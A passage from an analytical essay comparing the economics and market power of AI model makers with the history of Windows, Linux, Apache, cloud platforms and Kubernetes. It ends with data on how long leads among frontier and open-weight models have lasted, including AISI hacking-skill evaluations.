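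The federal government and a group of states sued in May 1998. In June 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for applications. A year later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, kept part of the case and threw out the rest:

- It upheld the finding that Microsoft had a monopoly in PC operating systems and had used some unlawful means to keep it.
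- It reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had not shown that there was a distinct browser market with barriers to protect a winner.
- It sent back the claim that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows, for the lower court to judge by a different standard.
- It cancelled the order to break up the company, partly because the trial judge had held no hearing on disputed facts about the remedy and had given secret interviews to journalists.

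The government then stopped trying to split the company and settled. Microsoft had to disclose some of the interfaces and protocols that Windows used and could no longer punish computer makers for offering rival software. A court supervised these terms until 2011. The terms made it easier for other companies' programs to work with Windows, but they came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. The appeal judges had already noted that more than six years, "an eternity in the computer industry", had passed since the earliest conduct in the case.

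Internet Explorer did not stay dominant for as long as Windows. Its share peaked above 90 per cent in the early 2000s, and Microsoft then went five years without releasing a major new version. Firefox, which grew out of code Netscape had released to the public, began to take users from 2004. Google's Chrome appeared in 2008 and passed Internet Explorer in 2012 by StatCounter's measure. Most people who switched were still using Windows. Switching was easy because the new browsers were free and opened the same web pages. Google could also advertise Chrome to everyone who visited its search page.

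Microsoft eventually rebuilt its browser on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome. Anyone may use Chromium, but Google employs most of the people who work on it and has the most say over its direction. Chromium therefore falls somewhere between Windows and Linux. Its licence lets others copy all the code and develop it separately, but few companies could afford to maintain their copy alone.

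### The Unix vendors and Linux

Linux became widespread by replacing operating systems that companies owned. Bell Labs created Unix, an operating system for larger computers, in 1969. By the early 1990s, Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and others each sold their own version of Unix, usually with their own hardware. Together they led the market for powerful servers and workstations. A customer who wanted to leave Sun had to replace both the machines and the operating system.

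Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of Linux in 1991. He soon put it under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code but requires people who distribute altered versions to share their changes on the same terms. Linux worked like Unix, so programs written for Unix needed only modest changes to run on it. It also ran on cheap Intel-compatible PCs, which were improving quickly.

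In 1999, the judge in the Microsoft case did not think Linux could challenge Windows. Linux had between ten and fifteen million users, most of whom ran it on servers. He doubted that enough volunteers would write and maintain the variety of programs that ordinary PC users wanted. He was right about personal computers, where Linux still has only a few per cent of the market. This was less of a problem on servers, because customers needed far fewer kinds of program, many of those programs already existed for Unix, and the engineers choosing the software could adapt it.

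He also assumed that volunteers would do most of the work, but companies came to pay for it. IBM, which sold its own version of Unix, announced in 2000 that it would spend a billion dollars on Linux the following year. A free operating system hurt Sun more than IBM, which could still earn money from the hardware and services it sold with Linux. Sun's yearly revenue peaked at about $18 billion in 2001, and Oracle bought it in 2010 for about $7 billion. By November 2017, Linux ran on all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers.

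The Unix vendors' lead lasted roughly twenty years. Linux did not need to be much better to end it, because it was cheaper, it was similar enough to Unix that customers could switch without rewriting all their software, and it did not depend on a single supplier that might raise the price or abandon it. Microsoft sold many server systems to businesses that already used Windows on their PCs, but its near-monopoly on PCs did not extend to servers.

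Some companies have made a lot of money from Linux without controlling it. Red Hat charged business customers for testing and supporting it, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019. The purchase gave IBM a valuable set of customers, but other firms remained free to sell their own versions of Linux.

A company can gain control through software built on top of a system that nobody owns, as Google did with Android. Google built Android on Linux and released the basic Android system for free, but kept control of the app store and the Google programs that most buyers outside China expect on a phone. Phone makers that wanted these had to accept Google's terms, so the fact that nobody owned Linux did little to free them from Google. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for conditions that required phone makers to install its search engine and browser and discouraged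 them from selling altered versions of Android.

### Apache

A web server is the program that sends a page to a browser when someone visits a site. In the early 1990s many sites used a free one from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Its main author left in 1994 and development stalled, so some people who ran websites began sharing their own fixes. They combined these fixes into a new program, Apache, and released it in April 1995. A year later it was the most widely used web server in the monthly survey by Netcraft, a British internet company.

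Netscape also sold web servers and hoped the popularity of its browser, Navigator, would help sell them. In early 1996 Navigator still had about four-fifths of browser use, but Apache was already ahead of Netscape's servers. Owning the browser gave Netscape little power over websites, because any browser could fetch pages from any server through the same public standard, and visitors could not tell which server a site used.

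Microsoft also failed to turn its desktop monopoly into control of web servers. From 1996 it included a free web server with the server edition of Windows, much as it included Internet Explorer with the desktop edition. But Apache's share of sites still rose to about 70 per cent in 2005. Microsoft's share later climbed to more than a third and then fell. The people who ran websites chose their software deliberately, unlike most PC owners, who used the browser that was already installed.

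Apache led for more than twenty years. Nginx, the program that overtook it, was released in 2004 by Igor Sysoev, a Russian engineer. It needed less memory to serve many visitors at once, which became more important as sites grew. It passed Apache between 2019 and 2021, depending on the survey. A site could change servers without its visitors having to do anything, so Apache's long lead is hard to explain by the kind of lock-in that protected Windows. Apache was free and reliable, and for most sites the gain from replacing it was too small to be worth the work.

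A 70 per cent share of web servers gave Apache's developers much less power over the web than the same share of browsers gave Microsoft through Internet Explorer. Apache's licence allowed companies to use the code in their own products, as IBM did from 1998. If the developers had tried to charge for the program or favour certain sites, users could have kept using the last free version.

### Amazon's head start in the cloud

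A cloud platform rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, so customers don't have to buy and run their own machines. Amazon opened its storage service in March 2006 and began renting out virtual computers that August. Microsoft's platform, Azure, became generally available in 2010. Google offered a limited service for web applications in 2008 but did not make its virtual computers generally available until 2013. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, later said that Amazon had a seven-year head start before it faced "like-minded competition".

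Amazon is still the largest supplier two decades later, but its rivals have closed much of the gap. These are approximate worldwide shares of spending on cloud infrastructure, from estimates by Synergy Research Group:

| Supplier | 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Microsoft | A little over 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Google | 5 per cent | 13 per cent |

Amazon's head start in cloud computing gave it a lasting lead, but it never had a monopoly. In 2017 Microsoft and Google together had about half Amazon's share of the cloud market, and by 2025 they had slightly more than Amazon. Amazon's share fell only a little, so the two gained share mainly from smaller companies. The whole market grew several times over during this period.

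Microsoft caught up partly by using its position in older software. Large companies already bought Windows, Office and databases from it, often under contracts that made Azure convenient to add. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that Microsoft's licensing terms disadvantaged Amazon and Google when their customers wanted to run Microsoft software. Microsoft's control of one layer thus helped it enter another, although this time it was the follower and its main rival was large enough to survive.

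Customers find it hard to leave a cloud platform once they have built on it. They may have written their programs around a database that only one supplier offers, trained staff on that supplier's tools and stored large amounts of data there. For years suppliers also charged customers for moving data out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dropped these fees in 2024 for customers who were leaving altogether, shortly after the European Union passed a law to phase out such charges. The other obstacles remain. They help a supplier keep existing customers much more than they help it win new ones, which helps to explain how Amazon could keep its business while rivals won much of the growth.

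Cloud platforms also show that an owner can profit from infrastructure built largely on free software. Amazon's customers run mostly Linux and other open-source programs, but they pay Amazon for the machines, the maintenance and the convenience. In 2024 its cloud business produced more than half of the company's operating profit. Few companies could copy its data centres or its experience of running them, even though anyone could copy the software.

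### Kubernetes

As the third-largest supplier, Google had reason to make moving between clouds easier. From about 2013, many developers began to pack programs into containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A large service may use thousands of containers, so it needs another program to decide which machine runs each one and to restart those that fail. Google had used such a system, called Borg, in its own data centres for about ten years, and few companies had as much experience with the problem.

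Google used Borg only internally. In June 2014 it announced Kubernetes, a new open-source program that drew on its engineers' experience with Borg. When the first full version came out in July 2015, Google handed the project to a new foundation with many corporate members, so that other companies could adopt it without relying on a competitor.

Several other programs did the same job as Kubernetes, including one from Docker, the company that had made containers popular, and one from Amazon. They competed for about three years, and by the end of 2017 Docker, Microsoft and Amazon had all announced support for Kubernetes. Amazon had the most cloud customers and its own product, but its customers still wanted the system that developers everywhere were learning. Arthur's model fits this case well. As more people used Kubernetes, it gained tools, trained staff and shared fixes that made it more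 attractive to others, and supporters of other systems switched once it was far enough ahead.

By giving up the chance to own the Kubernetes standard, Google got a cloud market in which Amazon did not own the standard either. A program that runs on Kubernetes in Amazon's data centres can move to Google's more easily than one written for Amazon's own system. It may still depend on Amazon's databases and security tools, so Kubernetes removes only some of the obstacles to leaving. Google's share of the cloud market has more than doubled since 2017, but its prices, its data tools and demand for AI also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the gain came from Kubernetes. Amazon also sells Kubernetes as a service and remains the largest cloud supplier.

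## What the infrastructure comparison suggests about AI companies

Google could afford to give Kubernetes away because it made its money elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case for AI in July 2024, when Meta released its largest Llama model for download. In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he recalled how Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix and predicted that AI would develop in a similar way. Other writers draw different forecasts from the history of infrastructure, with some expecting AI companies to earn very little from their models and others expecting them to keep far more of the gains than railways or power companies did.

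### The "Linux of AI"

Zuckerberg thought organisations would want a model they could adapt, run on their own computers without sending private data to a supplier, and keep using if the supplier changed its terms. He expected many companies to build services around such a model, as they had around Linux. Meta made its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving models away, whereas a company that sold access to models would be giving away its main product. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone.

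He expected Llama to become the most advanced family of models in the industry from 2025, which did not happen. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Llama had a middling reception from users and in independent rankings. In April 2026 Meta made a fresh start with Muse Spark, which it kept closed. It has since returned to open weights, but on different terms for different models:

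| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Free to download, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone may use, change and sell it |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Free for many developers, but larger companies need a separate licence to sell access to it |

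Glimmer is a small model that Meta trained to imitate a larger one. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The programmer Simon Willison called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026). Amanda Brock, who heads the advocacy group OpenUK, agreed that the licence has no commercial restrictions. But she pointed out that Meta had released only the weights, not the training data or code (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026).

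Muse Spark Open is far more capable. Meta had previously offered the model only as a closed product, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms". The main term, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, is that a company must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model over the internet if the company and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over the past twelve months.

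Under these terms, Meta's best open model is not much like Linux. Red Hat built a large business on Linux without asking anyone's permission. A company doing the same with Muse Spark Open would need Meta's consent once it reached a modest size, so Meta can influence who sells the model and at what price. The Chinese company DeepSeek sets no such limit, as Financial Express notes, and its models are closer to Linux in this respect. In *Open Source Wins*, Cox, who is in charge of AI models at IBM Research, complains about earlier "open" models that capped their users' revenue and disclosed nothing about their training data. He compares them to the free copies of Windows that Microsoft once handed out in developing countries to hold back Linux. IBM made money from Linux and releases its own open models, so it has an interest in the argument, but Cox's description of the licences is fair.

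Meta's changes of course are a bigger problem for the comparison. Linux would survive if any one of its corporate funders lost interest. People can keep running model weights they have already downloaded, but a single company pays to train each new version and can decide to keep the next one closed. Meta did this in April 2026, and *Life After Llama* reports that the decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama. Meta promised in August to open its stronger model and did so two months later. Whether it opens another depends on what it thinks it will gain.

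### Layers that nobody wants to compete on

Tim O'Reilly, a technical book publisher who took part in the early open source debates, thinks people pay too much attention to licences. AT&T's Unix grew through collaboration under a proprietary licence. OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, never attracted much of a community because outsiders could not easily extend it piece by piece. He argues that a market stays open when users can replace one component without replacing the rest. Apache, for example, remained a simple web server that anyone could add features to, while Netscape and Microsoft tried to build every feature into their own products.

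The components in AI are the model, the information it draws on and the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. O'Reilly welcomes the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets any application connect to any tool or data source. A foundation linked to the Linux Foundation now manages the protocol. O'Reilly is less happy that AI companies increasingly train a product's behaviour into the model's weights, where customers cannot see or change it. He compares the result to a rented appliance.

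His history is slightly oversimplified, since Microsoft's web server took more than a third of sites years after Apache overtook it. But he is right that shared standards were important, because they kept Netscape from using its browser to control web servers. If every harness can work with every model, the owner of a popular model will have similar trouble controlling the software around it.

InfoWorld's *How much will openness matter to AI?* argues that open source wins only when everyone needs a technology and no one wants to compete on it. No company gained much by having a better server operating system than its rivals, so Google, Facebook and Amazon shared the cost of improving Linux and competed on search, social networks and cloud services. The column predicts that AI companies will make their money from closed products, such as specialised agents and exclusive data, built on open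 models.

This explains the history well, including why Linux did much better on servers than on personal computers, where Microsoft had strong reasons to compete. It is bad news for open models as long as companies think having the best model will make them rich. Communications of the ACM reports that in 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said an open model might someday match GPT-4, but that companies would have much more powerful private models by then and the gap might even grow.

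But an open model can hold down prices without being the best, as long as it is good enough for the job. A company with other sources of income may also want to make models unprofitable for everyone else. Zuckerberg has said that other AI companies' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta, like Google, can use its advertising revenue to undercut them. IBM's support for Linux hurt Sun in much the same way. Such a strategy could make AI cheap without spreading control over it very widely. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) warns that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power.

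### Why selling access to models may not pay

If models become a layer that nobody can profit from, the companies that train them need another way to recover their costs. *Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, 2026) compares AI with six industries that needed huge investments before they could serve many customers. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, where Akash Kapur is a visiting fellow.

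| Industry | What happened to the companies that built it |
|---|---|
| Railways | High returns at first, then too much track, thin margins and many bankruptcies |
| Electricity | Thin margins, although cheap power transformed other industries |
| Telecoms and fibre | Capacity rose 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and shares lost about $2 trillion in value |
| Airlines | Typical net margins of 2 to 4 per cent, often too little to repay investors |
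| Cloud computing | High margins, because customers find it hard to leave |
| Chipmaking | High margins for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips |

In the first four industries, most of the gains went to customers and to companies that built on the infrastructure. Early profits were a poor guide to later ones. American railways earned an estimated 15 per cent a year up to 1860, counting indirect returns, before competition reduced their profits. The two exceptions deserve more weight than a count of four to two suggests, because one of them, cloud computing, is the industry most like AI.

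Narayanan and Kapur also have a theoretical reason to expect thin margins. In the nineteenth century, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered what happens when companies sell identical products and customers always buy the cheapest. Suppose two AI companies each spend $2 on chips and electricity to produce a million tokens, the small pieces of text in which they measure a model's output. If one charges $5, the other can charge $4.99 and take every customer. They keep undercutting each other until both charge $2:

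price = marginal cost = $2

At that point neither can gain by changing its price. A company that charged $2.01 would lose all its customers, and one that charged $1.99 would lose a cent on every million tokens. But at $2 neither recovers any of the billions it spent on training. Economists call this a paradox because two competitors are enough to eliminate the profit.

Most industries escape this result because one of its assumptions fails. Narayanan and Kapur think that AI models come unusually close to meeting all of them:

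- At least three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) make leading models that perform similarly, and public tests let customers see this.
- Their costs are similar, because new methods of training spread quickly.
- They can all sell everywhere, whereas many railways had a local monopoly.
- They would struggle to fix prices, because customers could turn to slightly weaker models.
- Customers can switch easily, often by using software that sends each request to whichever model they choose.

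The theory also assumes that each company could serve the whole market, which is not true today. A company whose computers are fully used has no reason to cut its price, since it could not serve the extra customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI companies to keep high margins for this reason. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the shortage of computing capacity will end as companies build more data centres and make their models more efficient.

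They are forecasting a mature industry. They expect margins to settle only when the race to train better models slows down, and for now each company has to stay in that race to remain in business. Their argument is therefore weakest for the period of rapid progress in which a decisive advantage would be most likely.

They also calculate why AI companies could not simply make up for thin margins by selling more. They start from estimates that investors will put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume that companies must recover this over five years with a net margin of 5 per cent:

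$4–8 trillion / 5 years = $0.8–1.6 trillion a year

$0.8–1.6 trillion / 0.05 = $16–32 trillion in revenue a year

The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. However, the calculation mixes two kinds of profit. An airline's net margin of 3 per cent is what remains after subtracting, among other costs, a share of the cost of its planes. If AI companies' 5 per cent were also a net margin, it would already account for that year's share of the cost of their data centres. The calculation works only if the 5 per cent is their profit before subtracting the cost of the data centres.

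The estimate is also very sensitive to the margin. If AI companies had half of their revenue left to pay for data centres, they would need revenue of $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth as much. That would still be an enormous business, but the difference supports the main point that AI companies need a way to charge well above their running costs.

### Five ways to keep customers

Narayanan and Kapur see only two ways out of the commodity trap. A company can gain something close to a monopoly, as TSMC did, or it can sell products that customers find harder to replace than a model. They call the second option moving "up the stack", from the model to finished products, then to software that runs a business and finally to AI agents that work like employees. A similar strategy worked for IBM, which moved from hardware to services, but telecom companies tried for years to sell more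 than connections and mostly failed.

They describe five kinds of moat, meaning a barrier that keeps customers from leaving or stops competition from driving down prices. The first comes from what a customer builds up around a model. A company that uses the same supplier for years will store its documents there, write instructions for its own tasks and redesign its work around the system. It could switch to an equally good model but would have to rebuild all of this. An AI agent embedded in every team might know so much about the company that managers could not do without it. For now, though, older software suppliers such as Salesforce and SAP hold much of the data that an agent needs. Open standards of the kind O'Reilly favours could also make it easier to switch suppliers.

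Another moat is a network effect like the one that protected Windows. AI companies have not built one yet. OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, but Narayanan and Kapur count it as a failure. They think training on customers' work could create a stronger effect, because more customers would improve the model, which would attract more customers. Most businesses have been unwilling to share their data for this.

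Meta offers a cheaper version of its service to customers who let it train on their requests and the model's answers, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. These customers pay $0.20 per million output tokens instead of $4.25, but can send only 60 requests a minute. Such a large discount suggests that Meta considers the data valuable. It is unclear whether the data will improve Meta's models enough to attract other customers.

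Contracts can also keep customers from leaving, for example by committing them to spend a minimum amount over several years. But large buyers negotiate these terms, and competition authorities can easily see them. Bundling AI with something people already buy may be more effective. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in its office software, and Google does the same with Gemini. To the customer, the assistant seems to cost nothing extra, much as Internet Explorer did. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable software to bundle their models with, and often rent computers from their competitors.

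Some barriers depend on the people who use AI. Workers may forget how to do a task without AI or become skilled with only one company's tools. Users may also grow attached to a particular model. OpenAI, for example, restored GPT-4o after users protested its removal. When customers can't easily judge the quality of advice or writing, they may stay with a supplier they trust, as they do with lawyers.

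The last of the five is a way to charge locked-in customers more. A supplier could charge for results, such as each customer complaint it resolves, instead of for tokens. Both sides could then cheat, the customer by putting several problems into one complaint and the supplier by closing complaints without solving them. Narayanan and Kapur do not expect this method to work soon, because AI companies know too little about their customers' operations to measure results.

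Most of these moats are still predictions. Bundling has the best historical support, but it favours Microsoft and Google over companies that specialise in AI. The comparison therefore gives some reason to expect lock-in, but little reason to expect the company with the best model to benefit from it.

### Why AI companies might keep more than railways did

Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, observes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that investors in railways, electricity and telecoms often lost their money, but society kept the benefits. He fears that AI will be worse for the public than earlier infrastructure was.

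In the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage. Yet when a farmer in Iowa sent grain to Chicago, the railway received only the freight charge. The farmer kept the gains from reaching a larger market. Those gains could pay for machinery and fertiliser or make it worthwhile to specialise in one crop. Similarly, electricity let factory owners replace a central steam engine and its belts with a motor on each machine, so they could arrange the machines to suit the work. The power company charged for electricity but received no share of the extra output.

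Kshirsagar gives three reasons why the owners of infrastructure could not take more, and argues that none of them holds back the largest AI providers:

- **Prices.** Regulators eventually made railways and power companies charge rates that bore some relation to their costs. No regulator limits the price of a token.
- **Information.** A railway knew how much grain a farmer shipped, but not which crops were most profitable. An AI provider can see which applications use its models heavily and what kinds of requests they send.
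- **Entry.** Railways lacked the skills to run farms, and regulators stopped them from expanding into their customers' businesses. Microsoft and Google already sell applications and could copy the successful ones that other companies build on their models.

He also thinks customers hand over more of their business to an AI provider than they did to a cloud company. Netflix rented Amazon's computers but ran its own programs on them, whereas a company that rents a model relies on the provider for the reasoning.

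His point about entry is the strongest of the three, since Microsoft's campaign against Netscape showed that a platform's owner can harm a company that depends on it. On information, he describes what providers could do but cites no case in which one used a customer's activity to copy its product. His point about prices depends on competition. Charging per token resembles charging per unit of electricity, because the bill rises with use but the seller gets no fixed share of the customer's profit. Where no law limits prices, a provider can charge more only if its customers have no better alternative.

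Kshirsagar thinks competition will be weak because AI companies have formed alliances with the owners of large data centres, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. These alliances have since become less exclusive. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AI companies still depend on a few cloud providers, but they can bargain with more than one.

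Kshirsagar also worries about what would be left after a crash. Railway track lasted for decades, power stations lasted forty or fifty years, and much of the fibre laid in the 1990s is still in use. New owners could buy these assets cheaply and use them. But he puts the useful life of AI chips at only one to three years, because they wear out and better ones replace them. If AI companies went bankrupt in 2027, a newcomer that bought their two-year-old chips could not use them to compete with Microsoft or Google.

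Three years is probably too short for many uses, since cloud companies usually expect their servers to last five or six years and older chips can still run smaller models. The buildings and power connections will last longer. But he is right that old chips will not help anyone train a leading model. So an AI company must keep buying new chips to stay ahead, whereas a railway could rely on the same route for decades. This favours companies with large and steady incomes.

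### What kept past margins thin

Kshirsagar thinks infrastructure made so little money for its owners mainly because of regulation. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, instead attributes the low returns mostly to competition between companies that had built too much and were selling nearly the same thing. Which explanation is right affects how far their forecasts apply to AI, which currently has plenty of competition but little regulation of prices.

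Telecoms and airlines support the competition theory. The price of fibre capacity crashed because too many companies had laid cable, not because regulators lowered it. The United States stopped regulating air fares after 1978, and airlines still had thin margins in the following decades. Electricity fits Kshirsagar's account better, because most power companies had no local competitors and could have charged much more if regulators had let them.

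Railways fit both. Many went bankrupt in the 1870s and 1890s, before regulation had much effect. By Kshirsagar's own account, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 did not effectively limit railways for nearly two decades. Regulation therefore cannot explain why the early builders failed, but it does help explain why the few groups that later controlled most of the track could not take a larger share of what farmers and manufacturers earned.

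Competition may keep AI prices down as long as several companies make similar models. If only one or two remain, customers will not have the protection that regulation eventually gave railway users. The two sides agree on much of what should be done. Narayanan and Kapur want rules that help customers move their data and connect rival products, and they want them adopted before lock-in becomes severe. Kshirsagar supports similar rules, as well as public access to computing power for people who develop open models.

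### How a model differs from an operating system

Both sides of this argument treat AI as something a company sells to others. Operating systems, web servers and railways were worth little to their owners unless other people used them, but an AI model might be valuable to its owner even if nobody else had access to it.

An AI model that can write code and run experiments may help to build its successor, whereas a better version of Apache did not help its developers much with writing the next one. A company could then gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Companies may also have ordinary commercial reasons to restrict access. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, expects leading companies to let their sales of direct model access decline to protect more profitable products. Rivals would then find it harder to buy the best models and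 build on them. The history of infrastructure software provides almost no evidence about whether AI companies would withhold their best models, because the owners of that software had so little to gain from withholding it.

Models also cost money every time someone uses them, because answering each request takes chips and electricity. Microsoft, by contrast, could sell another copy of Windows for almost nothing. A free licence therefore removes only part of the cost of using a model. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run at home, but this takes two high-end Apple computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* adds that businesses may need considerable computing power and expertise to run open models on a large scale. An open model can therefore free its users from one AI company but leave them dependent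 on chipmakers and cloud providers.

AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model gives customers a reason to compare suppliers again. An operating system, by contrast, can keep its users for decades. Switching is also easier than it was for Windows users, because people write instructions for a model in ordinary language and can give the same instructions to a rival model on the day it comes out. Switching will become harder if customers begin to rely on stored memories and on agents that work with only one supplier.

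Frequent retraining also weakens the comparison with Linux. When a programmer fixes a fault in Linux, everyone can get the fix in the next version, and these fixes accumulate for years. People can adjust their own copies of an open-weight model, but nobody has a reliable way to combine thousands of these changes into a better model. The company that released it usually has to train the next version at great expense. Openness lets a community find new uses for a model, but does much less to share the cost of improving it.

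The choice of examples makes openness look more successful than it was. Linux, Apache and Kubernetes are famous because they succeeded. A list of the main open alternatives to commercial software in 2000 would also have included OpenOffice and Linux for personal computers, which took little of the market from Microsoft. Narayanan and Kapur were more careful, since they included two industries in which builders kept large profits. But in all of these cases, the companies operated under governments much stronger than they were.

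### Prices, margins and power

The comparison can support testable forecasts about business. If Zuckerberg's prediction was right, open models should handle most ordinary work, and many companies should be able to sell access to them without needing one owner's permission. Narayanan and Kapur's argument implies that the price of model access should fall close to the cost of running the model, while products that are hard for customers to leave should keep much higher margins. If Kshirsagar is right, providers with their own cloud platforms and applications should take a growing share of what their customers earn. These outcomes could occur together, with cheap open models handling routine tasks and large businesses locked into expensive products.

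None of them would settle whether an AI company could overpower its rivals or a government. Narayanan and Kapur call it highly implausible that a company might use self-improving AI to leave everyone else behind, but they save their reasons for a longer paper. They assume this will not happen when they forecast thin margins, so the forecast is not evidence against it.

Profit is also a poor measure of coercive power. Airlines carry billions of passengers a year at thin profit margins, but raising those margins to 50 per cent would not enable them to threaten governments. The first atomic bombs earned nothing but gave the United States a power no other country had. An AI company might lose money on every token it sold and still have an unreleased system that could break into its rivals' computers.

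## How long leads in AI have lasted

An unreleased AI system that could break into rivals' computers would give its owner power over those rivals only until they had an equally good system. Public records of AI models since 2023 give some idea of how long that takes. Analysts can measure how long one model stays the best, how long the next developer takes to match it, or how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. The last two are clock-time leads, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

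### How long the best model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research institute, ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into a single score. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from AI developers and the people who wrote the tests. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap represents roughly six months of progress.

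Epoch AI measured leads by counting the days from the release of each model that beat all earlier ones to the release of the next model to do so. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

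A new leading model sometimes comes from the company that was already in the lead. Going by the dates and scores in the same data, OpenAI replaced its own best model several times. It held first place from September 2024 to March 2025 and again from April to November 2025, with Google leading for about three weeks in between. Since GPT-4 lost first place, a single company has held it for up to seven months at a time, much longer than a typical model has.

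But a company can stay first for seven months even if rivals match each of its models sooner than that, as long as it releases a better one before they do. The table lists four OpenAI models that led the index and, for each, the first model from another company to score at least as high.

| OpenAI model | Released | First rival to match it | Released | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 84 |
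| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | May 2026 | 84 |

These gaps of eight to fifteen weeks support the forecasters who expect advantages to spread. Kokotajlo's argument depends on a lead equivalent to 30 years of the Industrial Revolution. For even the longest gap in the table to match that, progress would have to be about 106 times as fast as it was then, and his range stops at 100. A full year's lead, which OpenAI nearly had with GPT-4, would require progress only 30 times as fast, well within his range. Another lead of that length would be strong evidence for his argument.

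Small differences on the index mean little. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had outscored GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. A later table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, with a margin of uncertainty nearly 12 points wide. Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader, and estimates that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear differences. Scores may change again, because Epoch's *Our latest work* includes a new statistical method for the index from November 2026.

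### How far open models trail

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models overall. It put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points.

The months and the points do not fit together well, because at 14 points a year a gap of 8 points is worth nearly seven months. Part of the trouble is that companies release models every few weeks or months, so an open model's score usually falls between the scores of two closed ones. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to deal with this. One can measure from the closest leading model above the follower, from the closest one below it, or between smooth lines drawn through both sets of scores. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scores 152.7 and makes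 a convenient example:

- The closest leading model above it is Gemini 3 Pro (153.4), which came out 7 months earlier.
- The closest one below it is GPT-5 Pro (150.5), which came out just over 8 months earlier.
- It is 8.6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which is worth about 7 months at 14 points a year.

All three answers are well above the four-month average, so four months is probably a low estimate for mid-2026. Later results on particular skills also show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks in October 2026. On a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

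The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. A longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

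AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has fewer test networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. However, the comparison includes closed models only up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and no open model had yet matched them.

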